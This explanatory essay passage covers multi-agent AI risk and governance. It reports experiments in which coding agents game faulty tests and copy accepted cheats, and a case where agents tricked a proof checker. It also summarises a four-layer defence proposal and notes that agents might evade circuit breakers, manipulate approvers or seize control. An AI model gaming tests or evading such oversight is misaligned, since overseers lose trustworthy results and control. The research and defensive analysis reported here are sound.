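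When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs, which marked each one "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a cheating program marked "accepted", 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions that said the system accepts programs that pass the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents given the same sentence, 30 cheated. The agents seem to have taken a description of the marking system as permission to cheat.

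Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. Agents can still learn from a rejected program how to pass the faulty test. Cheating also carried over within a conversation, where 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of this difference disappeared.

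Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted agent that always cheated. Each agent saw the programs of six neighbours, with no label showing whether the system had accepted them. On one problem, cheating rose from 11 per cent of agents to 30 per cent within three rounds. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated despite the planted cheater, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

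Warnings from honest agents held the rate of cheating to 12 per cent instead of 30, but they were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In a team experiment, 82 per cent of agents cheated after a warning if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 per cent if the record didn't label it.

Most of the experiments used one small OpenAI model, and results differed a great deal between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. A mixture of models might therefore resist the spread of cheating better than copies of one model, but the experiments didn't test this because all the agents in the networks ran on the same model. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so buyers can't rely on the brand to tell them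 which model is honest.

The experiments may exaggerate the problem, because every task had a faulty test and the first cheat was usually planted. But cheating has also started without being planted. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a team of agents working on mathematical proofs, in which one agent discovered how to trick the proof checker. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs. The team had soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

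If the 100 agents fail independently, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one fails, and when any do, it is usually only one or two. If failures spread in this way and 34 per cent of the other agents copied the first one, as they did after the reviewer's rejections, about 35 would fail. Even if the owners had chosen 100 different models, the agents would not be independent, because they read each other's work.

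### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues designed a four-layer system of defences mainly for a patchwork AGI, though they think it would be useful for any large group of agents.

1. *Market design*. Agents trade services inside a controlled space, and reach the outside world only through monitored gateways. Each agent has an identity tied to a legal owner. Before taking on risky work it puts up a bond, which it loses if it acts maliciously. Circuit breakers slow or stop trading when activity surges, much as they do on a stock exchange.
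2. *Baseline agent safety*. Each agent has to meet minimum standards before it can enter, such as resisting manipulation by other agents. Overseers must be able to stop it, along with any work it has passed on to others.
3. *Monitoring and oversight*. Software watches for signs that a patchwork AGI is emerging, and trained people can investigate and intervene.
4. *Regulation*. The law holds a group of agents liable as a unit, as it does a corporation. Insurers charge more for riskier agents, and limits on computing power stop any group from dominating.

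They acknowledge several weaknesses. The market is valuable only if agents can affect the real world, but any channel that allows this could also let something dangerous out. People are supposed to approve important actions, but agents could swamp them with requests or manipulate them. Agents may learn to stay just below the level of activity that triggers a circuit breaker, so the overseers would have to keep some triggers secret and change them. Safety checks also take time and money, which gives careless agents a commercial advantage unless customers will pay extra for certified ones. Finally, somebody has to run the central machinery, and a powerful company or the agents themselves might take control of it.

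The layers also need to fail independently, which is the same problem as with the 100 agents. If each layer misses one dangerous action in ten, and the misses are independent, only one in 10,000 gets past all four. But the proposal relies on AI to judge agents' work and help monitor them. If those judges and monitors run on the same model as the agents, they may share a blind spot. In the worst case, all four layers would miss the same actions, and one in ten would get through.

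It is also unclear who could impose such rules. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organization governs every agent, systems in which several organizations agree on common rules, and open environments in which nobody governs all the agents. In an open environment, failures can arise between agents, beyond the reach of any single organization's controls. The proposal is therefore easiest to carry out where control is most concentrated. OpenAI could apply most of the four layers to its own 10,000 agents now. Personal agents that shop and send email on the open internet need the layers more, but nobody has the authority to make all their owners join.

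### Testing models and restricting access

Testing each model before release is the best defence against a fault in shared weights, because one good test protects every copy. If testing catches nine in ten of these faults, the chance that all 100 agents fail together drops from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Testing is less useful against failures between agents. A tester who ran Vaid's agents one at a time would have seen 7 per cent cheat and had no reason to expect 94 per cent. Vaid suggests that evaluators let agents see other agents' graded work. This would catch some of these failures, but no laboratory can reproduce every group an agent might join. Testing also can't protect against someone who downloads a model and removes its safeguards.

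A developer can instead restrict who uses a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes that developers of open-weight models use a risk assessment to decide how openly to release each one. Restricting access works while few developers have models with the restricted ability. But it also leaves the strongest AI with a small group, which is what Davidson and his colleagues fear.

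To make the restriction last, a government would have to stop other developers from catching up. Supporters of this *nonproliferation* approach argue that AI could help people attack infrastructure or make biological weapons, and that enough people would want to. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, rejects the approach as unrealistic and more authoritarian than the alternative. As a capability gets cheaper, a government would have to watch more and more computers to contain it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was somewhat enforceable only because the weapons need enriched uranium. AI chips are the nearest equivalent, but once somebody has trained a model,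 anyone can copy it.

### Preparing for spread

Toner wants society to prepare for dangerous AI abilities to spread. When an AI first shows a new ability, using it is usually expensive and few people can do so. The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* calls the period before the ability becomes widely available an *adaptation buffer*. In that time, software companies could fix flaws, for example, and firms that make DNA to order could begin screening their customers.

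Whether this works depends on how long the defence takes. For Mythos the buffer was about seven months, judged by general ability. A phone maker can send out a security update in days, but a hospital may take years to replace an old scanner. Defenders also can't use the buffer until they know about the ability. If a company spends four of the seven months using a model in secret, everyone else has only three months to prepare.

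Slowing the leading developers can shorten the buffer. If the leader reaches an ability six weeks later but its followers don't slow down, everyone still gets the ability on the same date, and the buffer shrinks from seven months to five and a half. It stays the same only if the followers slow down too, perhaps because they were distilling the leader's model. A delay can still be worthwhile if the leader's own model is the danger.

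### What one company's delay achieved

In November 2026 Anthropic provided a test of how much one company can achieve by slowing down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

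Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the 42-day delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days in a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continued, so its staff could presumably keep finding better methods and use them when training began. The delay could therefore be costly for the company and hardly affect when the danger arrives.

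Despite this estimate, the delay could still have been useful, because it gave Anthropic the time it wanted, six weeks, to work on security and alignment. Amodei also hopes other companies will copy such choices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Companies may well copy practices that are easy to adopt, but giving up six weeks of a three-month lead is much harder, and Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruiting.

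Restricting how a company uses its models seems to gain more time than delaying a training run. As an experiment, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei suggests that legislation could require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives these median estimates.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
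|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The second row generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model, and its estimates are highly uncertain. The mathematician Olle Häggström still thinks 14 days is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once AI is improving itself rapidly, so the waits would total 84 days.

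Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and partly by spreading power across more companies and countries. Spreading power would make the slowdown harder to maintain, because more developers would have to keep to it. If each developer independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping an agreement to slow down, the chance that all of them keep it is 81 per cent with four developers but only 36 per cent with 20. Governments would need good inspections to make up the difference. Lifland thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary, because making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

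### An invented decision

In this invented example, a government chooses a safety plan without knowing which form AI will take. It can put inspectors and tight security at a few developers, or pay to defend hospitals, networks and laboratories everywhere. Each number is a plan's spending plus the harm it fails to prevent, in arbitrary units.

| Plan | AI is concentrated | AI is widespread |
|---|---|---|
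| Guard a few developers | 2 | 10 |
| Broad defence | 6 | 4 |

Let p be the probability that AI is concentrated. Guarding the developers has an expected cost of 2p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 8p, and broad defence one of 6p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 2p. Guarding is cheaper when

10 − 8p < 4 + 2p, or p > 0.6.

A government that puts the probability of concentration at 55 per cent should therefore still choose broad defence, because guarding the wrong few developers would do so much harm. If it could combine the two plans with a loss of 5 under either form, the combination would be best when the probability of concentration is between 50 and 62.5 per cent.

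The government's choice of plan could also affect the form AI takes. If the probability of concentration is 50 per cent, the expected loss is 5 with broad defence and 6 with guarding. But if the guards also kept newcomers out, and so raised that probability to 70 per cent, the expected loss with guarding would fall to 4.4. The government would then have to be sure that its figure of 2, the loss with guarding if AI is concentrated, included the risk of a coup.

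The example also shows how much a forecast of AI's form is worth. At p = 0.6, each of the two original plans costs 5.2 on average. If the government knew the form in advance, its cost would be 2 if AI was going to be concentrated and 4 if not. That averages 2.8, so a perfect forecast would be worth 2.4. If the government were already 95 per cent sure of concentration, the same forecast would be worth only 0.3.
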